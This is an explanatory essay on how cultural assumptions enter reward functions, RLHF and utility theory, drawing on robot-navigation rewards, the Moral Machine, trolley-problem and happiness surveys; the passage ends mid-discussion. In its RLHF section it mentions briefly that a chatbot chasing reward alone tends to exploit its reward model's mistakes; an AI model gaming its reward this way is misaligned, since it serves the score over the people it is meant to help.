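# Cultural bias in reward design, and whether diverse feedback can correct it

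## What is a reward function, and who decides what it rewards?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome an AI system might bring about, or to each answer it might give. Reinforcement learning trains a system with such a rule. The system tries things out, the rule scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to raise its scores. Somebody has to write the rule, or pick the people whose judgements will be used instead, and either way the system is trained on a view of what counts as a good outcome. Cultural bias in reward design arises when that view is common in one society but unusual in others that the system also affects.

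A reward function differs from a utility function, which ranks outcomes numerically by how much a person or group prefers them. The training algorithm receives the reward function, which may reflect those preferences poorly.

### A reward written by hand

The designer of a delivery robot for busy pavements might want parcels to arrive quickly without bothering pedestrians, so several times a second the robot gains points for speed and loses points for crowding someone. The designer must choose how many points to give for speed, how many to deduct for crowding, and how close counts as crowding. With more points for speed, the trained robot will squeeze past more people, and with a larger deduction for crowding, it will deliver parcels late. No measurement of the street can determine how much delay is acceptable to spare a pedestrian discomfort.

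Real robots have rewards of this form. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) describes penalties for coming uncomfortably close to a person and, in some systems, for intruding into a group's space. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, trained a small wheeled robot with such a function and published the weights. At each step of 0.15 seconds, the robot gains at most 0.02 points for speed. A comfort penalty starts once it is within half a metre of the centre of a pedestrian's body, and grows with closeness and speed. At full speed and a quarter of a metre, the penalty is 0.15 points, over seven times the most the robot can gain for speed. The robot loses 50 points for driving into a pedestrian for whom it should have stopped, and 30 for hitting a wall. It loses only 3.5 for touching a pedestrian who walks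 into it when it is nearly stationary, or who comes at it from the side or from behind, because the team judged that the robot is not wholly responsible in these cases. The gap between 50 and 3.5 therefore reflects a judgement about blame. The team chose the weights in preliminary training runs to balance the terms, which is an engineering criterion and not a measure of what pedestrians want.

*Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026), a paper on robots in dense crowds, makes different choices. Its robot gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 20 for hitting a person, and receives no discomfort penalty unless it comes within 25 centimetres of someone.

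The distance people find comfortable varies by country. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, asked 8,943 people in 42 countries to mark on a drawing how close someone could come in conversation without making them uncomfortable. For strangers, the national averages ran from about 80 centimetres in Argentina to about 140 in Romania, according to the British Psychological Society's account of the study. These figures do not transfer directly to robots, because they come from paper questionnaires about human conversation, not from people passing a machine on a pavement. But they make it hard to treat any single comfort distance as neutral.

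In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators among those whose interests a driving reward should serve. They add that values and driving culture differ by region, so an ideal design might need many reward functions. Published reward functions fell far short of that. Knox and colleagues compared the total reward for a drive that ends in a crash halfway with the total for staying parked, and seven of the nine functions they could check gave the crash the higher total. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where this matters less.) All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error. They trained the system, looked at its behaviour, changed the weights, and repeated this until they were satisfied.

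That was in 2021, but Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, still describe trial and error as common among experts. Designers who work this way test a reward function against their own sense of good behaviour. If that test could miss an error in seven papers that drivers anywhere would reject, it would probably also miss an assumption that everyone in the laboratory shares. Shi and Knox propose instead to fit the weights by asking someone to choose between pairs of imagined outcomes, with each answer ruling out some of the remaining possibilities. The procedure always produces a consistent set of weights, whoever answers, but it doesn't determine who should answer.

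### Learning the reward from people's choices

Nobody can write down weights for a good answer to a question about a family quarrel. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this: in the summary of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it replaces hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) divides the standard procedure into three stages, namely fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. In more detail it runs like this:

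1. Developers start from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text, and fine-tune it on examples of good answers.
2. They give it a prompt, and it produces two or more candidate answers.
3. A rater, working from the developer's instructions, picks the better one. Many such records make up the preference data.
4. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with an extra layer that outputs a single number.
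5. The chatbot answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot towards higher scores.

The raters supply choices and the reward model has to supply numbers, so step 4 needs a bridge between them. The usual one, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that answer A beats answer B = exp(reward of A) ÷ (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

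With rewards of 2 and 1, the formula predicts that raters prefer the first answer 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same figure, since only the difference counts. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training works backwards from the raters' choices, adjusting the rewards until those choices become as probable as possible. The formula has no term for who is choosing, so if a rater in Lagos and a rater in Oslo pick opposite answers, training fits a single set of rewards to both choices.

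In step 5 the highest reward does not simply win. Developers also penalise the chatbot for drifting away from the model it started as, because a chatbot that chases reward alone tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty, which actual training only approximates:

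probability of an answer after training = base model's probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Z makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1. β sets how heavily the reward counts against the penalty for drifting from the base model. At β = 0 training changes nothing, and as β grows the reward increasingly overrides the base model's original probabilities. Suppose the base model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 2. With β = 1, B rises to about 40%. With β = 3, it reaches 83%. (Many papers attach β to the penalty instead, so a larger β means less change.) An answer that the base model almost never produces can therefore stay rare even when raters like it, so the outcome depends on the base model's training text as well as on the raters.

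Not every developer trains a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes direct alignment algorithms, which train the chatbot directly on the preference data. These methods still train the chatbot to favor the responses that raters chose.

### Written rules and observed behaviour

A developer can also give the rater's job to another AI system. The developer writes rules for good answers, and an AI grader uses them to compare two candidate answers. Its choices replace the human choices in step 3. Developers call a full set of rules for a model's behaviour a model specification; Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, calls its own a constitution. The developer's staff normally write the rules, though members of the public have occasionally contributed. Applying the rules still requires judgement. If a rule requires answers to be respectful,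 the grader, itself trained on text and human judgements, determines what counts as respectful in each case.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make sense of people's observed behaviour. If drivers keep well back from cyclists even when it slows them down, the inferred function gives distance a heavy weight. Shi and Knox cite a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell as the seminal work. The method is attractive because people do not have to put their values into words. But behaviour reflects circumstances as well as wishes, and a commuter pressed against strangers on a full train does not necessarily like being there. The method therefore needs an assumption about how people's actions relate to their aims, and that assumption may not hold everywhere. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which brings many kinds of human feedback under one formal framework,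 warns that a robot with a wrong model of the person can infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. It also describes the relation between designers' and users' objectives as unclear, and does not assume that users' objectives should always take priority, since designers may need to fix some constraints in advance in a safety-critical system such as a car.

### Culture, priors and the meaning of bias

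Culture consists of the norms, beliefs and habits that members of a group learn from one another. Studies commonly use country as a convenient but rough stand-in for it. In Sorokowska and colleagues' data, a measure of collectivism did not predict how close people would let strangers come, but temperature did. Each extra degree in the yearly average was associated with a preferred distance about 0.8 centimetres shorter. Women on average wanted slightly more distance from strangers than men did. A gap between two countries is therefore not by itself evidence that their people hold different values, and many people's views differ from their national average.

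Psychologists call the societies that supply most of their samples WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Research on personal space also relied on narrow samples. Sorokowska and colleagues note that many early cross-cultural studies took place in the United States, with foreign and native students as participants, and that nobody had examined spacing preferences in African countries. A finding from such samples can seem true of all people until someone tests it elsewhere, and a designer who relies on it may build in a local habit without noticing.

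A cultural prior is an assumption about what is good, common in one culture and not in others, that a system starts with and keeps unless evidence changes it. This use of "prior" is looser than the one in Bayesian statistics, where a prior is the probability assigned to each possibility before the evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule determines how far each new observation shifts it. A cultural prior need not be a probability, and no rule determines how much evidence would change it. The half-metre comfort distance in Vaglio and colleagues' robot, for example, is a constant that training will not alter. The formula for the trained model is closer to the strict sense, since it multiplies a starting probability by a factor, as Bayes' rule does. But that starting probability comes from the base model and measures how likely a text is to continue in a certain way, not how likely the answer is to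 be good. Differences in starting point can persist through training. Christian and colleagues cite two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but built from different base models. For the greatest thing ever, in one word, one model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the other to variants of "Freedom".

Bias is a departure from some standard, so the word means little until the standard is specified. The standard could be the preferences of the world's population, the preferences of the people who use the system, or a moral norm that holds regardless of what either group thinks. The same robot can meet one of these standards and fail another. A robot that works only in Buenos Aires and keeps 80 centimetres from everyone would roughly match the average preference of the people around it, but would come too close by the averages of most other countries.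 Even in Buenos Aires, it would violate a norm that nobody should have to put up with closeness they find uncomfortable, because many people in Argentina want more room than the average.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses two kinds of standard. For opinions, Elle compares reward models' scores for survey answers with the answers of all respondents and of particular groups, and stresses that these questions have no "correct" answers. For stereotypes, there is a right answer of sorts, because the test's makers labelled the stereotyped options in advance. One of the two opinion datasets comes from surveys of the American public. A reward model could match it perfectly, and so count as unbiased by that measure, while being far from what most of the world thinks.

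## Which assumptions about a good outcome come with a utility function?

A utility function can in principle rank outcomes in any order. People who talk about maximising utility usually have something more definite in mind: each person has a score for how well their life is going, and the best decision produces the highest total. That picture rests on five assumptions:

- All goods fit on one scale.
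- More is always better.
- The individual is the unit whose good counts.
- It makes sense to add individuals' scores together.
- Only outcomes count, not the roles, duties or rites involved in reaching them.

Together these assumptions come close to utilitarianism, the doctrine that people should do whatever they can expect to produce the most good and the least bad in the long run, counting everyone's good equally. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, in a chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), calls this the dominant view of how to program automated systems. He says part of its appeal is that pleasures and preferences look like things a programmer could quantify.

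An invented case shows how much the assumptions matter. An adult child with an ageing parent receives a job offer in a distant city. If the child leaves, the child's life satisfaction will be 9 out of 10 and the parent's 4. If the child stays, the child's will be 5 and the parent's 7.

| Rule | Leave (child 9, parent 4) | Stay (child 5, parent 7) | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 13 | 12 | Leaving |
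| Highest score for the worse-off person | 4 | 5 | Staying |
| Smallest total distance from an ideal of 7 | 5 | 2 | Staying |
| Duty to care for a parent | Forbidden | Permitted | Staying |

Everyone here agrees about what will happen to the family. The rules disagree only about what makes one result better than another.

### More is always better

The sum credits the child with every point up to 9, but many people would not aim so high. The Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness* describes a "holistic" outlook, with roots in Buddhism, Hinduism and Confucianism, in which life is always changing and full of contradictions. People who share it tend to seek a balance of good and bad experiences, and they report lower ideal levels of happiness in surveys. Yukiko Uchida, a psychologist at Kyoto University, adds that people in Japan avoid maximising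 partly because always seeking more could harm others.

The rule with an ideal of 7 is a crude version of this outlook, since it treats the child's two extra points as being as bad as a two-point shortfall. A gentler rule would ignore points above 7, so leaving would score 11 and staying would still score 12. If points above 7 counted for half, both options would score 12.

Moderation also has Western defenders. Paul Bain, one of the psychologists behind the surveys, compares the wish for balance to Aristotle's golden mean. Some modern philosophers go further and defend "satisficing", or choosing what is good enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, they think settling for a moderate amount can express a virtue, not just save effort for something better.

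### The individual is the unit

In the table, the bond between parent and child matters only through its effect on two separate scores. Much African moral thought instead starts from such bonds. Metz quotes the theologian Bénézet Bujo, who holds that a person in Africa is "from the very beginning in a network of relationships" and that this network is the source of the person's dignity. Not every African thinker agrees, and in another traditional account that Metz describes, dignity comes from vital force, an invisible energy from God that each human being has.

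Groups can matter in their own right too. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981 gives peoples, as well as individuals, rights to resist domination and to control their natural resources. Metz imagines foreign powers enslaving a small African people to mine minerals for the foreign powers' economies. If enough foreigners gained, the sum of individual welfare could favour the enslavement and count against resistance. Many Western philosophers would condemn the enslavement as firmly as Metz does, but they would tend to appeal to the rights of each enslaved person.

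A designer might respond by giving the relationship its own score. If staying improved that score by more than one point, the total would favour staying. But this treats the relationship as one more thing that two people have, whereas Bujo sees it as part of what gives them dignity.

### Individuals' scores are added

Adding 9 and 4 assumes that a point of satisfaction means the same for the child as for the parent. Nobody can check this from the answers, because two people may use the same scale differently. The result is also fragile, because the total favours staying once a point for the parent counts for more than one and a third points for the child.

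Ubuntu, an ethic from southern Africa in which people become fully human through their relations with others, offers another way to settle the matter. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising Metz's account of it, describes a practice in which everyone sits together until they reach a solution, with no split between majority and minority. The family might agree that the child will take the job for a year, or that the parent will move too. Neither option is in the table, and a sum can only compare the options someone has listed, so talking may produce solutions that a sum would miss. But a system that must act within seconds can't wait for consensus, and a family's agreement may reflect who has the most power at home.

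### Only outcomes count

A child who accepts a duty of care cannot decide from the scores alone. Confucian thinkers appealed to *li*, a traditional code of ritual and propriety that specifies how people in each role should behave, such as a son towards his father. Metz finds a similar priority in the African principle of "family first", which holds that if you can save either your mother or a stranger, it is wrong not to save your mother. A utilitarian would toss a coin if the outcomes were equally good, and save the stranger if doing so were slightly better. Metz concludes that a household robot should by default save its owner's mother before a visitor.

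He also points out that maximising can forbid generosity. Suppose a mother and her son are both hungry, and she would benefit slightly more from the only portion of food. A strict maximiser would have to say that she must eat it, although most people think she may give it to him. Similarly, the child with the job offer gives up four points by staying so that the parent can gain three, and a strict maximiser would have to call this a mistake because it lowers the total.

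Rites are harder still to fit into an account based on outcomes. In ancient China, the Mohists, followers of the fifth-century BCE thinker Mozi, attacked the expensive funerals and long mourning that Confucians defended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism*, they asked whether these customs made the poor richer, increased the population, protected people in danger or brought order. The Mohists argued that benevolent people should abolish the customs if they did none of these things.

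Mozi answered the claim that respectable people had always held such funerals with a story about a country where families ate their first-born sons and called it good for the younger brothers. A customary practice can still be wrong, which is a serious objection to building a custom into a reward function merely because it is local. But this does not show that consequences are the only other standard for judging practices.

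### What the mathematics requires

So far the word "utility" has meant well-being. In decision theory it has a thinner meaning, which comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list its four axioms. They concern a person's preferences among outcomes and among gambles that lead to them:

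- **Completeness:** the person can rank any two options, either preferring one or regarding them as equally good.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** preferences vary smoothly with probability, so a tiny enough risk of a terrible outcome can be worth taking.
- **Independence:** a preference between A and B stays the same if both options come with the same chance of some third outcome C.

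If someone's preferences meet these conditions, a utility function can describe them. The person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

Suppose the child would most like to leave with the parent's blessing and would least like to leave after a quarrel, with staying somewhere in between. To find the numbers, we can set the utility of the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, then offer the child a choice between staying for certain and a gamble on the other two. If the child has no preference when the chance of a blessing is 70%, staying has a utility of 0.7. The endpoints are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, and a scale from 0 to 100 would describe the same preferences, so the theorem gives no way to compare one person's numbers with another's.

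The theorem also doesn't favour any particular idea of the good. If someone's ideal is 7, their utility function can peak at 7. If someone cares about a relationship or a duty, the description of each outcome can include whether the relationship survived and the duty was done. A Confucian son with complete and consistent preferences has a utility function, and it may well rank staying first. Four of the five assumptions therefore come from what designers choose to measure and how they combine the measurements, not from the theorem.

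This neutrality has limits. An absolute duty conflicts with continuity, because someone who holds one would refuse even a one-in-a-million risk of breaching it, whatever the reward. Reward functions are also less flexible than utility functions. They usually score each moment separately and add up the scores, as the one for Vaglio and colleagues' robot does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such a function cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise unless the designer includes the promise in the system's record of the present moment.

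Addition can return by another route. The usual technical argument for it in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values, is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences meet the four axioms, that the AI system's do too, and that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one option to another, so does the system. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

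U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome, U₁ is the first person's utility function and w₁ is its fixed weight. The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because a risk-neutral person who did not know whose life they were about to live would assign each life an equal chance.

Harsanyi's premises already contain a view about fairness. Anyone who rejects the sum must reject one of them, and even the requirement to respect unanimous preferences, which looks hardest to give up, can be disputed. Suppose the parent and child can either both have a 4, or toss a coin that gives one of them a 9 and the other a 1. The toss gives each an expected score of 5, so if the scores measure their utilities, both prefer it. The rule that ranks outcomes by the worse-off person's score favours the certain 4, because the toss always leaves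 someone with a 1. A person who cares about how family members actually end up could reasonably overrule the preference that parent and child share.

### Values without a common scale

Of these assumptions, only the single scale is built into the theorem, through the axiom of completeness. Many philosophers reject this assumption. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says incommensurable items "lack a common measure" and notes that philosophers have used the word for a jumble of related ideas. Here, two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good.

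The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but this does not seem right.

The child's decision could have the same structure. Suppose the child thinks neither leaving nor staying is better, and the employer then raises the salary slightly. The new offer is clearly better than the old one, but the child may still not think it better than staying. No utility function fits these judgements, because if leaving and staying had equal utility, the higher salary would make leaving better, and if they had unequal utility, one would have been better from the start.

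One reply to this argument is that the child may simply not know enough to see which option is better. John Broome and others think "better" is vague. Like "bald", it has borderline cases, so it can be indeterminate which option is better. Broome's main argument for this depends on a principle to which other philosophers have offered many counterexamples. Chang herself proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". She suggests that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity. We can compare them, but not by placing both at points on one line. Whichever account is correct, a designer who assigns exact numbers to such options adds precision that the judgements lack.

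People still have to choose when they cannot rank their options. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes optimising, which means picking an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, which means picking one that is not worse than any other. If leaving and staying are incommensurable, neither is optimal, but Sen's maximiser may choose either.

A standard objection is that this freedom can lead to losses. A person might choose music over law, later switch to a slightly worse legal career, then to a slightly worse musical one, and finally pay to get back the musical career she started with. Each step looks permissible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen showing that a person can avoid such losses by never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the worse legal career because she had already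 rejected a better one. Incomplete preferences need not be irrational, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people had them.

Raz's other case is about an offer of money to leave one's spouse for a month. He thinks that refusing to compare money and companionship is part of what makes someone capable of companionship at all, not that companionship is worth more than any sum. In his view, this refusal depends on a social convention about marriage. Chang objects that incommensurability would then vary with the conventions people take part in. That may be a weakness in a theory of value, but it matters in practice for reward designers, because people in one society may refuse to compare goods that people elsewhere readily trade against each other.

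### How Western are these assumptions?

Metz calls utilitarianism "characteristically western" and points to Hobbes, Bentham, Smith and Mill, as well as to cost-benefit analysis in government and profit-seeking in markets. This is plausible as a claim about influence, but it does not show that only Westerners have thought this way, or that most Western philosophers have.

The Mohists are the clearest counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits them with the world's earliest form of consequentialism, the view that consequences determine what is right, more than two thousand years before Bentham. They wanted to promote material wealth, a large population and social order, which belong largely to the community, rather than individual happiness. Order included people fulfilling their roles well, such as fathers being kind and sons being devoted. A Mohist could therefore count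 the child's devotion as part of the good outcome, in addition to the parent's 7. The Mohists also judged general practices more than single acts, so they would probably have asked which custom of caring for parents was best for society.

Mencius, a Confucian critic of the Mohists, said that their ideal of caring for everyone amounted to renouncing one's own father. According to the encyclopedia, this criticism is unfair because the Mohists asked for similar concern for everyone, not identical treatment.

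Within the West, Immanuel Kant held that nobody may use a person merely as a means, however good the result. Aristotle's ethics centres on virtue and a flourishing life, with no total to maximise. Metz calls Kantianism the other major Western theory and says that Kantians share two of his four African objections to utilitarianism, because their theory protects human dignity and allows people to sacrifice their own happiness for others. He thinks group rights and special duties to family may be harder for Kantians to explain. The critics of a single scale are mostly Western too. Jean-Paul Sartre, for example, wrote about a pupil torn between joining the Free French Forces and staying to help his mother, which is almost the same dilemma as the child's.

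The label "Western" fits fairly well when the assumptions are that the good is individual well-being and that the right act is the one that produces the largest total. It fits concern with outcomes in general poorly, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem even less well. Replacing a "Western" utility function with an "Eastern" or "African" one would also hide disagreements within those traditions, such as the ancient one between Mencius and the Mohists.

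### Learning values from choices

A designer might hope to avoid all this by learning what people want from what they choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the assumptions come back in the learning method. They use the word "preferentist" for a cluster of four views:

- People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility.
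- A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning both assume that a reward or utility function describes people's preferences well.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object mainly that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. It records that someone ranked one answer above another, but not whether they did so because it was kinder, more honest or merely shorter. Without the reason, a system has little basis for predicting what the person would want in a new situation. They suggest modelling human decisions in three stages, in which people evaluate the options by separate values, weigh those values against one another where they can, and then decide. A system built on this model could report that a choice is hard, because it could keep several scores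 instead of combining them into a total that hides the conflict.

They accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or checking homework, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality and a single number does little harm. For a general assistant, they propose aiming instead for the standards that fit its social role, which everyone affected should negotiate and agree on. They argue that RLHF already works partly in this way, since raters typically judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. In their account, a good assistant would help the child make an informed choice and then respect it, rather than tell the child which option is best.

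This is a better response to the dilemma than announcing 13 to 12, but it isn't culturally neutral. It treats the decision as the child's alone. Someone who believes families should decide such things together might expect a good assistant to suggest talking to the parent first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to decide what the assistant's role should be, so people would then disagree about what a good assistant does instead of what a good outcome is.

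Inverse reinforcement learning also has trouble capturing why people value things. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A system that watches her might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she values it only as a way to avoid the flu. A utility function can rank both being vaccinated and avoiding the flu highly, but it cannot express that she values the first because of the second. The system therefore cannot predict that she would skip the vaccination if she were already immune.

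Similarly, the child who stays at home could be acting out of affection, duty or a lack of money to move. If a sister then offered to take the parent in, a child who had stayed out of duty might feel free to go, while one who had stayed out of affection might not. A system that has only learned to reward staying would treat both children alike. If it learned in a place where most children stay for one reason, it could make mistakes in a place where they stay for another.

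De Font-Reaulx would have the system infer a network of values, in which some things matter for their own sake and others as means to them. That would help with Miriam, because the network could record that the child stays from a sense of duty. But he still gives every outcome a single number for how much the person values it, so the duty would be measured on the same scale as everything else. He cites neuroscience in support of a common mental currency, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that people can always reduce their values to one.

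## How much do people across the world disagree about good outcomes?

Researchers can check the assumption that more satisfaction is always better by asking people how satisfied they would ideally be. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) reanalysed two such surveys in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*. The older survey had 7,167 participants in 41 countries, and the newer one had 12,819 in 49. (The abstract gives a total of 61 countries, and the main table gives 66.) Participants filled in a standard life-satisfaction questionnaire for themselves, then again as they thought "the ideal or perfect person" would.

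In the newer survey, 97% put the ideal level of happiness at "a little happy" or higher, but only about 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the top of the scale but did not want to be happier. In Germany, 86% placed the ideal at "very happy" or above, while in Bhutan 81.5% placed it below that.

Krys and colleagues tested whether these ideals follow WEIRD characteristics by combining measures of individualism, schooling, technology, income and democracy into one score per country. The score's correlation with ideal satisfaction was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Happier countries also set higher ideals, but controlling for actual satisfaction only lowered the correlation to 0.51. The WEIRD score therefore accounts for about a quarter of the remaining differences between national averages. The pattern is strong but has many exceptions. In the team's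 ranking of countries, China and the United States are next to each other, a little below the middle, and Guatemala is well above both.

On the nine-point scale, the average ideal was 7.45 in northwestern Europe and 6.51 elsewhere. The team reports this gap as a Cohen's d of 1.93, the largest effect in the paper. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread around them, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. But this d uses the spread between country averages, which vary much less than individual answers do. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is plausible for such a scale, d would be about 0.6. A random northwestern European would then name a higher ideal than a random person from elsewhere about two times in three.

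Krys and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have described either the person they would like to be or the person they felt they ought to be. Other surveys rank countries somewhat differently. In studies by Paul Bain and his colleagues, which the Association for Psychological Science summarises, people in every culture set their ideals for happiness, freedom, pleasure and long life at 70% to 80% of the maximum on average. The ideals were lower in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan. Indonesia had the fourth-highest ideals of 27 countries in one of these studies but is towards the bottom of Krys and colleagues' ranking. The finding that most people don't want the maximum looks solid, but the surveys don't seem to reliably establish where any one country ranks.

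### Whose life should a car save?

The best-known global data on moral choices come from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Visitors to its website saw a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone and chose which of two groups the car should spare. The groups differed in size and in their members' age, sex, fitness and social status, and some included pets. Over two million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million decisions.

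*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the nine resulting preferences from strongest to weakest: sparing humans over animals, sparing more lives, sparing the young, the law-abiding, people of high status, the fit, women and pedestrians, and keeping the car on course. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so in a choice between the two, the young survived about three times in four.

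Awad and colleagues then took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar patterns. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** many East Asian and Islamic countries, including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Preferences for the young and for people of high status were weaker here.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. These two preferences were stronger here, as were those for women and the fit, while the preference for humans over pets was weaker.

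The clusters differ mostly in how much weight they give to shared preferences. The comparison also exaggerates these differences, because the team rescaled each preference by how much countries vary on it, so a small disagreement about pedestrians can look as big as a large one about age.

The clusters seem to reflect differences between societies. The more a country differed from the United States in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs, the more its people's choices differed from Americans' (a correlation of 0.49). People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and people in countries with stronger legal institutions were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally.

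But the website gave people no way to say that age or status should not count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave 2,352 people in the United States and Britain similar choices, and let about half of them choose to treat both groups equally. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but among those who could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did.

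Because "treat equally" is an appealing phrase, Bigman and Gray repeated the test with an option that explicitly described deciding whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%) and status (84.7%), although 53.1% now wanted it to favour people who were obeying the law. The first test covered only the United States and Britain, and the second only the United States, so they don't show whether the option would be as popular elsewhere. They do show that when people are forced to choose between two groups, their choice is weak evidence that they want a machine to act on that preference.

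### Trolley problems around the world

The same website also offered three older puzzles about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In *Switch*, a man can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In *Loop*, the side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the trolley hits one person and stops. In *Footbridge*, the man can save the five only by pushing someone in front of the trolley. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and acceptance followed the same order in all 42 countries.

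Willingness to sacrifice one person to save five varied a good deal between countries. Earlier studies often compared the United States with China or Japan and concluded that Easterners were more reluctant to make this sacrifice. The larger dataset also shows a gap in this direction, but the United States is among the most willing Western countries, while China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones. Generalising from those pairs would therefore overestimate the difference between East and West.

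Awad and colleagues suggest that relational mobility, meaning how easily people can make new relationships, helps explain why willingness to endorse the sacrifice varies between countries. People who endorse it seem less trustworthy to others, which matters more where friends are hard to replace. Across the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with willingness to sacrifice at 0.56 to 0.67. If the explanation is right, some of the difference could be in what people are willing to say rather than only in what they believe, although Awad and colleagues think social pressure may change people's beliefs too.

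They also interpret the shared order as a sign of basic cognitive processes. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this interpretation. Cultures could agree, for example, because they face similar problems in controlling violence.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested one possible cause directly. They recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries and varied whether the person making the sacrifice had to use physical force. Participants rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Force made it less acceptable in every cluster:

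| Cluster | People analysed | Drop in rating when force is needed | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 381 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Southern | 622 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Western | 566 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

These effects are modest, and here d does measure the gap against differences between individuals. Bago and colleagues also tested whether force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. The evidence that it does was very strong in the Western cluster and inconclusive in the other two. They had expected force and intention to matter more in collectivist cultures, but found no strong link between collectivism and people's judgements.

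### Fairness, risk and patience

Economists often study fairness with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish first player who expected this would offer almost nothing.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and reported the results in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (2005). No society behaved as the selfish model predicts. Yet average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to more than half in Lamalera, a whaling village in Indonesia. Awad and colleagues, citing this work, write that most people hold back from pure self-interest, but cultures have different expectations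 about what is fair.

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018) describes the Global Preferences Survey, the broadest source on risk and patience. The survey covered about 80,000 people in 76 countries, with questions about risk, patience, trust, generosity, and returning favours or punishing unfairness. Unlike the Moral Machine, it used representative national samples. Average preferences differed substantially between countries, but people within a country differed from one another even more.

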